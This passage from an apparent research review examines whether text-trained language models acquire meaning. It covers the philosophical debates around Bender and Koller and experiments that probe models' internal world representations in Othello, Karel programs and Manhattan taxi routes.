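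Some evidence suggests that real models learn structure of this kind. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) cites Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who found that a model trained on text recovered key features of how colours relate to each other. It also cites Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who found that language models could match their own structure to the real one after a few grounded examples. In an online discussion that Michael quotes, Bender herself agreed that a learner with a toehold somewhere could in principle get a long way by combining it with the patterns in language.

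The disagreement is about how much connection between words and the world a learner needs, and whether it can grasp anything worth calling meaning without any. If swapping "left" and "right" throughout a set of texts would produce another, equally likely set, a learner could never work out from the texts alone which word referred to which side, however many it read. But it could learn that the two are opposites and that someone who turns left twice ends up facing the other way, and it could keep track of whether the key is in the left drawer or the right one. A single demonstration would be enough for it to learn which side was which, but it could follow the story without one.

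Text is also an unreliable record of the world. People mention black sheep more readily than white ones because white sheep are unremarkable, and Michael notes that predicting text doesn't require treating true claims differently from commonly repeated ones. He describes a test by Allyson Ettinger in which BERT's top predictions were "bird" and "robin" for "A robin is a ___", and "robin" and "bird" for "A robin is not a ___". BERT failed to track meaning here, as this report defines it, because "not" reverses the truth conditions but barely changed the output. Michael suggests that BERT might still have had the relevant information, because its task was to predict words, not to make true statements. That is possible, but the test gives no evidence for it.

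### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill object that Bender and Koller assume reference is the key to meaning without showing it. People understand "justice", which has no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine", which can't have one. Even for ordinary objects, reference seems secondary. A country could have postage stamps of clear glass, or ones larger than a house for very large packages. Nobody has considered every possible stamp, so the word's meaning can't depend on anyone doing so. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that people call something a stamp roughly because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered.

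Conceptual role theory holds that a concept's meaning comes mainly from its relations to other concepts. The equation f = m·a relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them, and most people who use it can say very little about what these terms ultimately refer to. Similarly, a symbol means "and" only if it combines with the symbols for "true" and "false" in the right way.

Piantadosi and Hill think that text can reveal these relations because people's concepts shaped the text. They compare this to how researchers reconstructed the geometry of a physical system with several dimensions by measuring only one of them over time. The comparison shows that it is hard to tell by intuition what a learner could recover from limited data, but it doesn't show that text contains enough to recover human concepts. They treat that as an empirical question and say the evidence so far supports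 a partial yes.

Part of their standard is quite easy to meet. They say that a model has some important pieces of the concept of a stamp once it assigns a high probability to stamps going on letters so that the letters can be delivered. An N-gram model could reach the same probability by counting words. To show that it has much of the concept, a model would need to do more, such as assigning a high probability to the post office returning a letter without a stamp and a low probability to anyone needing a stamp for an email.

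Bender and Koller had anticipated this kind of reply. They argue that defining meaning only as a relation between words and some deeper structure that a system can learn from text leaves out the main function of language, which is to convey what people intend. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. They also say that researchers can't determine whether a model has meaning by looking at its design, training data or training objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Pavlick similarly thinks that researchers should settle the question by studying the models' representations, not by thought experiments alone.

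### Reference inherited from other speakers

A language model's words might refer to things even if the model has learned nothing about them. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) defends this possibility using externalism, a philosophical tradition developed by Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Suppose ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved this.

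Luke has never met Peano, and the one substantive thing he believes about him is true of Gödel instead. His use of the name still refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still refer to elms, because other speakers can tell them apart. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's training text consists of forms with a history of referring to things, and that this history might be enough for the model's own words to refer. They don't claim to prove that it is, because that depends on whether a language model belongs to the community in the relevant sense.

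The same tradition provides an argument against conceptual role theory. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knows any chemistry, people on both planets make the same inferences with the word "water", but the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on the other planet. If this is right, conceptual role alone can't determine reference. A defender of the theory could accept this and say that there is more to meaning than reference.

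The philosopher Steffen Koch also argues that models inherit reference. On the causal theory he uses, a name refers to whatever people first gave it to, provided that each later speaker intends to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Models may seem unable to meet this condition. According to Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Koch therefore considers a weaker one, which requires only that the speaker not intend to use the name differently. Green replies that if a woman talked about Barack Obama and then said she hadn't intended to refer to anyone, we would doubt that she had referred to him, although she meets the weaker condition. He adds that Koch's argument covers names and words for kinds of things, but not words such as "every", "not" and "must". This is a large gap if the question is about whole sentences, because their truth conditions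 often depend on those words.

Green prefers a more direct argument. Someone who knows no Swahili can still say "Mbwa anabweka" while respecting its grammar, and the words still mean that the dog barks. The philosopher J. L. Austin called this a phatic act. Green argues that language models perform phatic acts because they are sensitive to grammar, so their words have their usual linguistic meaning whether or not the models intend anything. He criticises Bender and her co-authors on the stochastic parrots paper for inferring from a lack of communicative intent that the text itself lacks meaning. That criticism seems right, since what a speaker means can differ from what the words mean. But sensitivity to grammar may not be enough for a phatic act, because Austin's definition says that the speaker utters words "as belonging to" a vocabulary, which may require some awareness that they are words.

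None of these arguments shows that a model has learned anything about meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen note that they ask whether a model's words relate to things, while Bender and Koller mainly ask whether a model can learn that relation. An N-gram model trained on the sentence about Peano gets the name from the same source as Luke did. If the name's history were all that mattered, the model's output would refer to Peano too, even though the model tracks almost nothing.

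### The argument from missing intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that an expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that language models don't have them. They conclude that a chatbot's sentences have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. A woman named Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a cricket bat, and everyone around her assumes she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" meant, even though everyone else understood her differently. The example is also a reply to the view that models inherit reference, because the history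 of the word "bat" leads back to both animals and sports equipment. They allow that a speaker can sometimes defer to someone else's intention, for example when Sita repeats a remark about a bat without knowing which kind was meant.

Other sentences are uncertain in the same way. After "Sita saw Maya from a distance", the sentence "She was wearing her red glasses" could be about either woman, and "Malik is quite tall" can be true of a five-year-old compared with other children his age but false compared with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to words that aren't ambiguous. Any set of sounds or marks could have had a different meaning under different conventions, so they think a speaker's intention is always needed to determine which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" can be about a car's trunk in British English but is about footwear in Canadian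 English. Intention alone isn't enough, since Sita can't say this to Canadians in Toronto and mean the trunk when she has no reason to expect them to understand.

The Sita examples are convincing about people, but they don't show that every meaningful sentence needs an intention behind it. The program that prints a random weather report has no intentions, yet its report "It is raining in Bergen" seems true when it is raining there. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the programmer's intentions gave the report its meaning. This is plausible, but it means that a system's output can have literal meaning without the system intending anything. They would then need to explain why the people who build and use a chatbot can't supply the intentions in a similar way.

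They have two reasons for thinking that models lack intentions. The first is Bender and Koller's point that a system trained only on text has no information about the things words refer to, and so can't intend to refer to them. The second is that the way models learn and process information doesn't produce the right attitudes. Piantadosi and Hill disagree. They distinguish intending to express a certain content from intending to achieve something by saying it. They think a model has the first kind of intention if its words come from an internal state that represents their meaning, and that it probably also has a limited form of the second, because its computations seem to involve some implicit planning.

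Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that chatbots are useful. In their view, meaningless outputs can still seem meaningful, and people can use them to gain true beliefs and even knowledge. Similarly, tree rings don't assert anything, yet someone who can read them can learn the tree's age. But a chatbot's answers are a reliable source of true beliefs only if they are true often enough when people read them in the ordinary way. The claim that the output has no literal meaning doesn't explain how that happens.

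### Training on images and checked answers

Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only on form. They accept that a model could conceivably learn meaning from text combined with grounding data, to the extent that the data represents what people intend. They also exempt models trained on reading-comprehension datasets, because these specify how pieces of text relate in meaning.

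The argument therefore mostly doesn't apply to current chatbots. Gyges points out in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that the major models since GPT-4 have learned from images paired with text, and that developers also train them using the results of running code and checking proofs. Gyges concludes that these models have access to meaning by Bender and Koller's own criteria, but the criteria don't support so broad a conclusion. A photograph labelled "coconut" can connect the word to coconuts, but it doesn't show why someone would mention one. Running code can teach a model what a Java program does, but not what a word like "coconut" refers to.

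Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument has a similar weakness. They deny that systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini have intentions, partly on the grounds that these systems learn from text alone. Their more general doubts about how models process information still apply to models that also learn from images, but this reason no longer does.

How much models learn from images is a separate question. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Marcus discusses a Stanford study in which leading models readily described images that nobody had given them. One model ranked first on a set of questions about chest X-rays without seeing any X-rays. High scores on questions about pictures can therefore come from patterns in the text. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes models that can reproduce an image accurately but fail to describe it in words. Training on both images and text did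 not fully connect what these models can draw with what they can say.

Bender and Koller might also object that pictures are not enough, because children learn language through interaction. They cite Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television and did not learn German. But television combines speech with pictures, so if this evidence applied directly to machines, it would suggest that models can't learn the names of things from captioned images. Some models clearly do learn them, which suggests that findings about how children learn are a poor guide to what a machine can learn.

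### What experiments on tracking can change

According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, researchers in the field were evenly split in a 2022 survey on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Some of them may have disagreed about what the models do, and others about what "understand" means, but experiments can only help resolve disagreements about what the models do.

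Conceptual role theory is the most testable view, because it makes meaning depend on how a model's internal states relate to each other. If a model's record of who has a key changes correctly when Ann gives the key away, sells it or loses it, then according to this theory the model has captured part of what those verbs mean. If the record changes only after the word "gave", the model has captured much less.

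Experiments can also test several of Bender and Koller's more specific claims. If a model trained only on the text of programs learns to work out what the programs do, the Java argument is wrong or depends on counting part of the text as grounding. If a text-only model follows unfamiliar stories by updating a record, it doesn't need to memorise infinitely many replies. Such a record would suggest that text contains more information about conventional meaning than Bender and Koller allow. They could still answer that nothing connects the record to real keys, and further experiments of the same kind would not settle whether meaning requires that connection.

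These experiments can't settle the dispute over inherited reference, because a name's history is the same whether or not a model keeps track of the person it names. They also can't settle whether a sentence needs an intention behind it to have a literal meaning. However, experiments could show whether a model that writes "bat" already has an internal state that distinguishes the animal from the sports equipment. Piantadosi and Hill would count such a state as an intention to express a certain content, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye need not.

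## Whether sentence probabilities reveal what follows from what

Bender and Koller argued that a learner could not work out what Java programs do from their text alone, and critics replied that the text contains unit tests. In these tests, programmers write lines such as "assert x == 3" to state that two expressions have the same value, and these assertions are mostly true. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied mathematically how much of a language's meaning a learner could recover from such assertions.

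The learner in their proofs has much better evidence than real text would provide. It can query whether any two expressions have the same value in any surrounding text, and the answer is always correct. After a finite number of queries, it must produce a representation of each expression. A separate program then uses the representations of two expressions to decide, without further queries, whether they have the same value in a given surrounding text. The learner succeeds only if this program is always right.

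### What a learner can recover from statements of equality

The learner can succeed on every language in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur, which Merrill and colleagues call a strongly transparent language. In simple arithmetic, for example, "2+6" is always 8. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings, shortest first, and uses the position of the first one that is equal to the expression. "2+6" and "5+3" both lead to "8", so they get the same position. This method would be far too slow to use in practice, but it shows that answers about equality contain enough information for the learner to succeed.

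Most programming languages are not strongly transparent, because the value of "x + 6" depends on what x is. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages in which this makes success impossible. Each language has a hidden number M, and its programs print "True" if some number n is smaller than M. M can be infinite, in which case they always print "True". Suppose the learner asks about n = 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000, gets "True" each time, and stops. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,000,001. The learner will build the same representation in both cases, but the right answer for n = 2,000,000 is different. Asking more questions doesn't help, because M could always be a finite number larger than any the learner has tried.

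*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives this theorem too much credit by presenting it as the formal version of Bender and Koller's argument. Asking whether the output equals "True" amounts to running the program, so a learner that could run it any finite number of times would also fail, because no finite amount of evidence can determine n. The standard of success also allows no errors. If n could never exceed a million, the learner could learn all it needed to know about M with about 20 questions, by halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues don't claim to have proved anything about natural language, although they expect it to be harder to learn than code.

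Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tried something similar with real networks. They trained a model with GPT-2's architecture on hundreds of millions of lines, each stating that two logical formulas had the same truth value without saying what that value was. A probe could then tell from the model's activations whether two new formulas were equal with 98.8% accuracy, compared with 49.9% for an untrained network. Accuracy fell to 79.9% when the language was changed so that some negations reversed the meaning of symbols elsewhere in the formula. This dependence on context made meaning harder to learn, but far from impossible. Training worked only if the text also included lines equating a formula with itself, which are rare in ordinary writing.

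They also tested GPT-2 and BERT on English. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are true in the same circumstances, but someone can want to meet Yuri Gagarin without wanting to meet the first person in space, if she doesn't know they are the same person. When a sentence combined a clause like the first example with one like the second, probes scored about 50%, which is chance, at identifying which substitutions preserved its meaning. This is a failure, but the models date from 2018 and 2019.

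### A test based on avoiding redundancy

Text contains clues besides statements of equality. People tend not to say things that their listeners can already infer. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) use this tendency to derive a test for entailment in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. One sentence entails another if the first cannot be true unless the second is. For example, "Rex is a poodle" entails "Rex is a dog", but not vice versa.

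Their model of a speaker follows the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that people try to be informative without saying more than they need to. After writing sentence x, a speaker writes sentence y with a probability proportional to

exp(α · I(y | x; w) − c(y))

where w is what the speaker believes about the world, I is the information that y adds for a listener who has already read x, c(y) is the cost of y (such as its length), and α is a positive number for how much the speaker cares about being informative.

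If x entails y, then y adds no information after x, so I is zero and only the cost matters. Ending the text, written $, adds no information either. The probability of y after x, divided by the probability of stopping there, is therefore exp(c($) − c(y)). This does not depend on x or on the speaker's beliefs. Repeating y straight after y also adds nothing, so it gives the same ratio. If x entails y, then

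p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where xy means x followed by y. In other words, y is exactly as redundant after x as it is after itself. Taking logarithms turns this into a score that is zero for entailment:

score = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

In the example below, all the probabilities are invented. Each ratio is the probability of writing y next, divided by the probability of stopping.

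| x | y | Ratio after x | Ratio after y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rex is a poodle | Rex is a dog | 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.002 / 0.2 = 0.01 | 0 |
| Rex is a dog | Rex is a poodle | 0.03 / 0.2 = 0.15 | 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01 | 2.7 |
| Rex is a poodle | Rex is a cat | 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001 | 0.002 / 0.2 = 0.01 | −4.6 |

"Rex is a poodle" has a positive score after "Rex is a dog" because it is worth adding. "Rex is a cat" has a negative score after "Rex is a poodle" because the two contradict each other. A long sentence is improbable after almost anything, and the comparison with repetition cancels out this effect of length.

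According to the original proof, the converse also holds, so a score of zero always means entailment. A later correction adds exceptions for sentences that nearly contradict each other. For example, most people who write "Rex is a poodle" believe he has four legs and would not add "Rex has three legs", but anyone who believes he has three has a good reason to mention it. These effects can cancel out and give a score of zero without entailment.

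The derivation makes the strong assumptions that people write only what they believe, that their listeners absorb everything the first time, and that the effort of producing a sentence never depends on what came before it. It also assumes that the language model has learned the probabilities perfectly. Merrill and colleagues estimated that, if the probabilities came from counting sentences in a corpus, applying the test to four-word sentences would require about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3's training data contained, and applying it to ten-word sentences would require about 10¹⁷. A network would have to generalise from far less. They doubted that current networks could, because the test needs the probability of a sentence appearing twice in a row. That almost never happens in real text, so estimating it badly has little effect on a network's training loss.

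The test worked, though imperfectly, in an artificial language with seven basic statements and three possible states of the world. Entailed pairs scored closer to zero than other pairs, even when the probabilities came from an N-gram model that used only the previous two statements as context. Simple counting can therefore produce probabilities that reflect entailment, so finding entailment in a large model's probabilities would not show how the model computes them.

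### In real models the test runs backwards

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on twelve models from six families, ranging from a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to Llama 2 with 70 billion. They used four large collections of sentence pairs that crowd workers had helped to build (RTE, MNLI, WaNLI and ANLI), and smaller sets that each isolated one feature of grammar or logic. They measured accuracy with ROC-AUC, the percentage of the time that the test correctly ranks a random entailed pair against a random pair without entailment. Chance is 50, and a value below 50 means that the ranking is wrong more often than right.

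The test distinguished the pairs well above chance, though not perfectly, on all four large collections, but only after the researchers reversed it. The theory predicts that an entailed sentence will score lower than one that adds something new, but in the real models it scored higher. After "Rex is a poodle," for example, "Rex is a dog" would typically score higher than "Rex is brown." Contradictions can't explain this pattern, because the theory already gives them low scores and the pattern remained when the researchers left them out.

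The reversed test also beat a baseline that used only sentence length, and it worked better for models that were better at predicting text. With the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the test's accuracy on three of the collections rose sharply after about a billion tokens of training. Merrill and colleagues also trained a small classifier to weight the four log probabilities in the score. Its weights on log p(xy) and log p(x$) had the same signs as in the reversed test, and its weights on the two log probabilities involving repetition were mostly smaller in magnitude.

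A model could produce some of these results by favouring words that have just appeared, since an entailed sentence often reuses words from the sentence before it. The smaller sets make this less likely to be the full explanation. After "Olivia saw Mia", the reversed test tends to favour "Mia was seen", which follows, over "Olivia was seen", which doesn't, though both reuse a name. But a preference for the most recent name would give the same result. The reversed test also worked for "all" and "some", while the original direction worked better for "and" and "or", and mostly for numbers. So no single version of the test identifies entailment correctly in all these cases.

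### Why people write what already follows

Merrill and colleagues suspected that people are more redundant than the theory allows. They took passages of six sentences from books, Wikipedia, news articles, reviews and online answers, and looked for cases where the first five sentences entailed the sixth. Depending on the source, between 0.24% and 1.88% of the final sentences were entailed. On a conservative estimate, the theory predicts at most about one in 22,000. Of these sentences, 44% repeated an earlier statement and 36% were summaries or conclusions. For example, one reviewer complains at length about a restaurant's oysters, then says they were fairly disappointing.

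Writing x several times before y did not restore the test's original direction. It should have done so if the reversal happened because writers repeat themselves in case a reader misses something, since few readers would miss a sentence that appears five times. The repetition made the reversed test more accurate, but adding blank spaces had a similar effect, so the model was probably just benefiting from the extra computation.

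Merrill and colleagues prefer an account based on explanations. A conclusion is easier to take in after the argument for it, so x may lower the cost of y. If Δ(x, y) is the size of that reduction and E(x, y) is the score in the original theory, the new score is

E(x, y) + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y)

When the reduction is large enough, entailed sentences score higher than others. A little evidence supports this. Inserting "James lives in Tokyo" between "Olivia lives in Paris" and "Olivia lives in France" should weaken the connection, and such insertions did lower the score in the largest models, though results for smaller ones were inconsistent. The account is preliminary and doesn't predict which constructions will follow the original direction. Merrill and colleagues also acknowledge that the models might be estimating some probabilities badly, in which case the reversal would be weaker evidence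 about people.

The results are still good evidence that the probabilities of strings carry some information about meaning, because a fixed formula can often pick out the entailed sentence from four probabilities alone. But an important assumption of the theory was wrong, because people often write down what already follows instead of leaving it out. A more general theorem in the 2022 paper does not need that assumption. It shows that if differences in meaning always affect the probability of at least some text, then some rule for reading entailment from the probabilities must exist. The proof does not show how to find the rule, and there may be no practical way to compute it.

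### Other evidence from probabilities

*Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (2023) represents a text's meaning by the probabilities that a model gives to all its possible continuations, which is one alternative to a formula about pairs of sentences. Comparing these distributions for two texts can show which one entails the other, which a simple measure of similarity cannot do. The method needs no prompt or further training.

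Models can also learn the form of an expression long before its meaning. "He can't lift a chair, let alone a piano" makes sense only if a piano is harder to lift. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) finds that models with about 400 million parameters can learn the meaning of constructions like this from text, but much later in training than the grammar. Smaller models, and models trained on about as much language as a person encounters, still showed a clear gap between grammar and meaning at the end of training. Fluent use of "let alone" is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned what it implies.

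A newer limit concerns what speakers intend. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, start from the equation

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

where M is the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context. The left side is how uncertain the meaning is to someone who has only the utterance. It equals the uncertainty that would remain even with the context, plus the amount that the context would resolve. From this they derive a ceiling on how often anyone could recover the meaning from the utterance alone, however much text they had learned from.

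Researchers tested the ceiling on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun and ask, in effect, "Have gum?", so the task was to identify the intended pronoun. The ceiling on accuracy was about 93%. A rule that copied the pronoun if there was one, and otherwise guessed "I", scored 85%. Classifiers using the activations of six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters did not do much better.

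Cheng and Cotterell note that the problem in both their work and the 2021 theorem is a missing connection to the world, although the methods are very different. But their ceiling would also apply to a person who read one subtitle without seeing the programme. Their definition of context also includes the earlier conversation, which a chatbot normally has. If the previous line was "I'm talking to you, Ann", a model can use it to work out who the question about gum is for.

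## Models trained on board games, programs and taxi routes

A language model's probabilities can carry information about meaning without showing how the model computes them. Studying that computation is easier when researchers know exactly what a text describes, which they rarely do with ordinary writing. Several groups have therefore trained small networks on sequences from simple worlds, such as a board game, where a short program can work out the true situation after every token. They want to know whether a network that only predicts these sequences develops a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of the world the sequences describe.

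### Othello from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so who placed it doesn't determine its current colour.

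The network, Othello-GPT, received each game as a list of up to 60 tokens, each naming the square where a player put a disc. The lists don't include the discs' colours or any description of the board, such as which squares are next to each other. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 games between expert players. In games not used for training, the top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the version trained on expert games, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

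There are far too many possible games for the network to memorise, but it might have memorised long stretches of them. To test this, the researchers trained another version without any games that began with a disc on C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the error rate was still only 0.02%.

A network could also pick legal moves using rules of thumb, without keeping any record of the board, so the researchers trained probes to read each square's state (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The table gives the error rates at the layer where each probe did best.

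| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on expert games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Probes on the untrained network beat the guess because even an untrained network passes on some information about the moves. But the two-layer probe had the same capacity in all three cases, and it recovered nearly the whole board only from the network trained on random games. The probe is therefore unlikely to have computed the board entirely by itself. This is still possible, because training might have arranged the list of moves in a form from which a probe could more easily learn to compute the board.

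### Editing the board

The strongest evidence comes from changing the board inside the network. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations x at the latest move in small steps:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's error measured against an edited board, and α is the step size. They repeated the step until the probe's output showed, for example, a black disc on E6 instead of a white one. They had to make the edit at successive layers, because later layers also use unedited activations and tend to restore the original disc.

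Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. If the edited board had N legal moves, the researchers took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors any legal moves left out and any illegal moves included. Over 1,000 positions, the unedited network averaged 2.68 errors against the edited board. After the edit, the average was 0.12.

They also edited boards into positions that no legal sequence of moves can produce. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the training data could have contained these positions, so the network must have computed legal moves from its record of the board rather than repeating patterns from past games. The rules it used must therefore hold outside the games it was trained on.

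Othello-GPT therefore has internal states that vary with the situation its tokens describe and affect what it outputs next. It learned these states from next-token prediction alone, which is a counterexample to the claim that training a network to predict sequences can only give it statistics about which tokens occur together.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes in that study did badly, and Li and colleagues concluded that any representation of the board did not have a simple linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation by using different categories. Othello-GPT records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, whereas the earlier probes classified discs as black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6%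 accuracy, while those for "black", "white" and "empty" never got above 75%.

The difference arises because a disc's color depends on the product of two values. Let v be +1 if the disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black exactly when v × t = +1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of v and t, and no such sum has the right sign in all four cases. A two-layer probe can do the equivalent of multiplying them, which is why the earlier two-layer probes succeeded.

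Similarly, a language model might track a key as held by "the person this sentence is about", which a linear probe for "Ann has the key" could miss.

The simpler code also made the activations easier to edit. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, which is about as good as the earlier method's result. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which left an average of 0.02 errors.

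From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT sometimes had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board, and this became more common towards the end. This does not fit the picture of a network that first computes the board and then the legal moves. Most of the few empty squares on a nearly full board are likely to be legal moves, so the network may be able to predict them without the complete board. But editing the board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for choosing moves, only some of which need the complete board.

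Later work has found similar records of the board in much smaller networks. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a replication using transformers, the design behind most current language models. The replication found a linear record of the board even in a transformer with a single layer, and clearer records in deeper ones. Researchers have also reported records of the board in networks trained on chess games.

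### Programs that move a robot

A computer program has a meaning that mathematicians can define exactly. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid with obstacles. The programs used five of Karel's instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker.

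Each training text contained five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after a program ran, followed by the program. The network trained on 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions each. After training, when given five unseen pairs of grids, it wrote a program that worked for all five pairs 92.4% of the time.

The training texts never showed where the robot was partway through a program. Jin and Rinard took the network's activations after each instruction it wrote and trained probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to where it started, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. A two-layer probe scored an average of 82.3% across the three.

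Even if the activations contained only the starting grids and the instructions so far, such a probe might have learned from the right answers what each instruction does and traced the robot's path itself. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the instructions meant while leaving the network and its programs as they were. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In another, all five instructions took on new meanings, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for example. They then traced where the robot would have gone under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict that from the same activations. If the activations held only the grids and instructions, the new meanings should have been just as easy to learn as the real ones.

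| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The real meanings were easier in every case, so the activations must contain some information about what the instructions do. Swapping left and right made the smallest difference, which makes sense because, without obstacles, the swap only mirrors the robot's path. The real meanings had no advantage early in training, when the network could write only a few repetitive programs.

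It is harder to say how much of the 82.3% comes from the network. A probe could score well on the changed meanings by converting the robot's real path into the new one or by tracing the instructions itself, and the experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities. The control also changes only the probe's task, not the network's activations, so it doesn't show that the network uses its record of the robot when it writes the next instruction. Jin and Rinard found that the probes' accuracy rose together with the share of correct programs in the second half of training, but two things that improve during training will correlate even if neither depends on the other. The Othello experiments give stronger evidence that a network uses its record, because they changed the record and observed the effect.

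The result still counts against Bender and Koller's view that developers would have to specially equip a learner to interpret unit tests. Karel's pairs of grids serve as unit tests, and an ordinary network learned to use them by predicting tokens, though Bender and Koller could call the pairs a form of grounding.

### Taxi routes and an impossible map of Manhattan

A network that predicts its sequences well may not have learned the world behind them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with driving directions. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and directions such as "north" and "east". One network trained on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths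 to imitate traffic, and a third on random wandering through the streets.

On the usual measures, all the networks' top-ranked turns were legal almost every time, and the networks found valid routes for 96% to 99% of new pairs of points. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. Linear probes on the activations identified the current intersection with at least 91% accuracy.

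A high rate of legal next steps can be misleading, though. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the grid, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Testing whether a network has kept track of the state may require looking many steps ahead.

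They proposed two such tests. In the compression test, the network gets two routes to the same corner, with the same destination. A car that went north and then east can be in the same place as one that went east and then north, so the same directions are possible from there. The researchers had the network generate 30 continuations after one route, using only turns to which it gave more than a 1% probability. They then checked whether it also gave each of these turns more than 1% after the other route. If it gave any of them 1% or less, it failed on that pair.

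The distinction test uses routes to different places. "North, north, west" might be possible from one corner but lead into a wall from another. Precision is the share of differences in the network's predictions that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that its predictions reflect. A perfect map would score 1 on every measure in the table.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
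|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression test is very strict. Suppose a network treated only one turn in 1,000 differently after the two routes, and each continuation had 40 turns. Thirty continuations contain 1,200 turns, so if these errors were independent, the network would pass only about 30% of the time (0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30). Rare errors could therefore produce a low score, but they would also make the score depend heavily on the number of continuations, and Vafa and colleagues report that it did not. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), which tests networks with sequences chosen to expose their errors, avoids the 1% threshold because results are sensitive to such settings. It also warns that probes can make an unsound world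 model look sound.

To see what the networks' directions implied, Vafa and colleagues drew a street map for each network from 6,400 routes it generated. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route could not otherwise continue. The map for the network trained on random wandering had streets that ran in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass above others. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the network's error rate, was much closer to the real one. So the network's mistakes were more than occasional random errors in routes from an accurate map.

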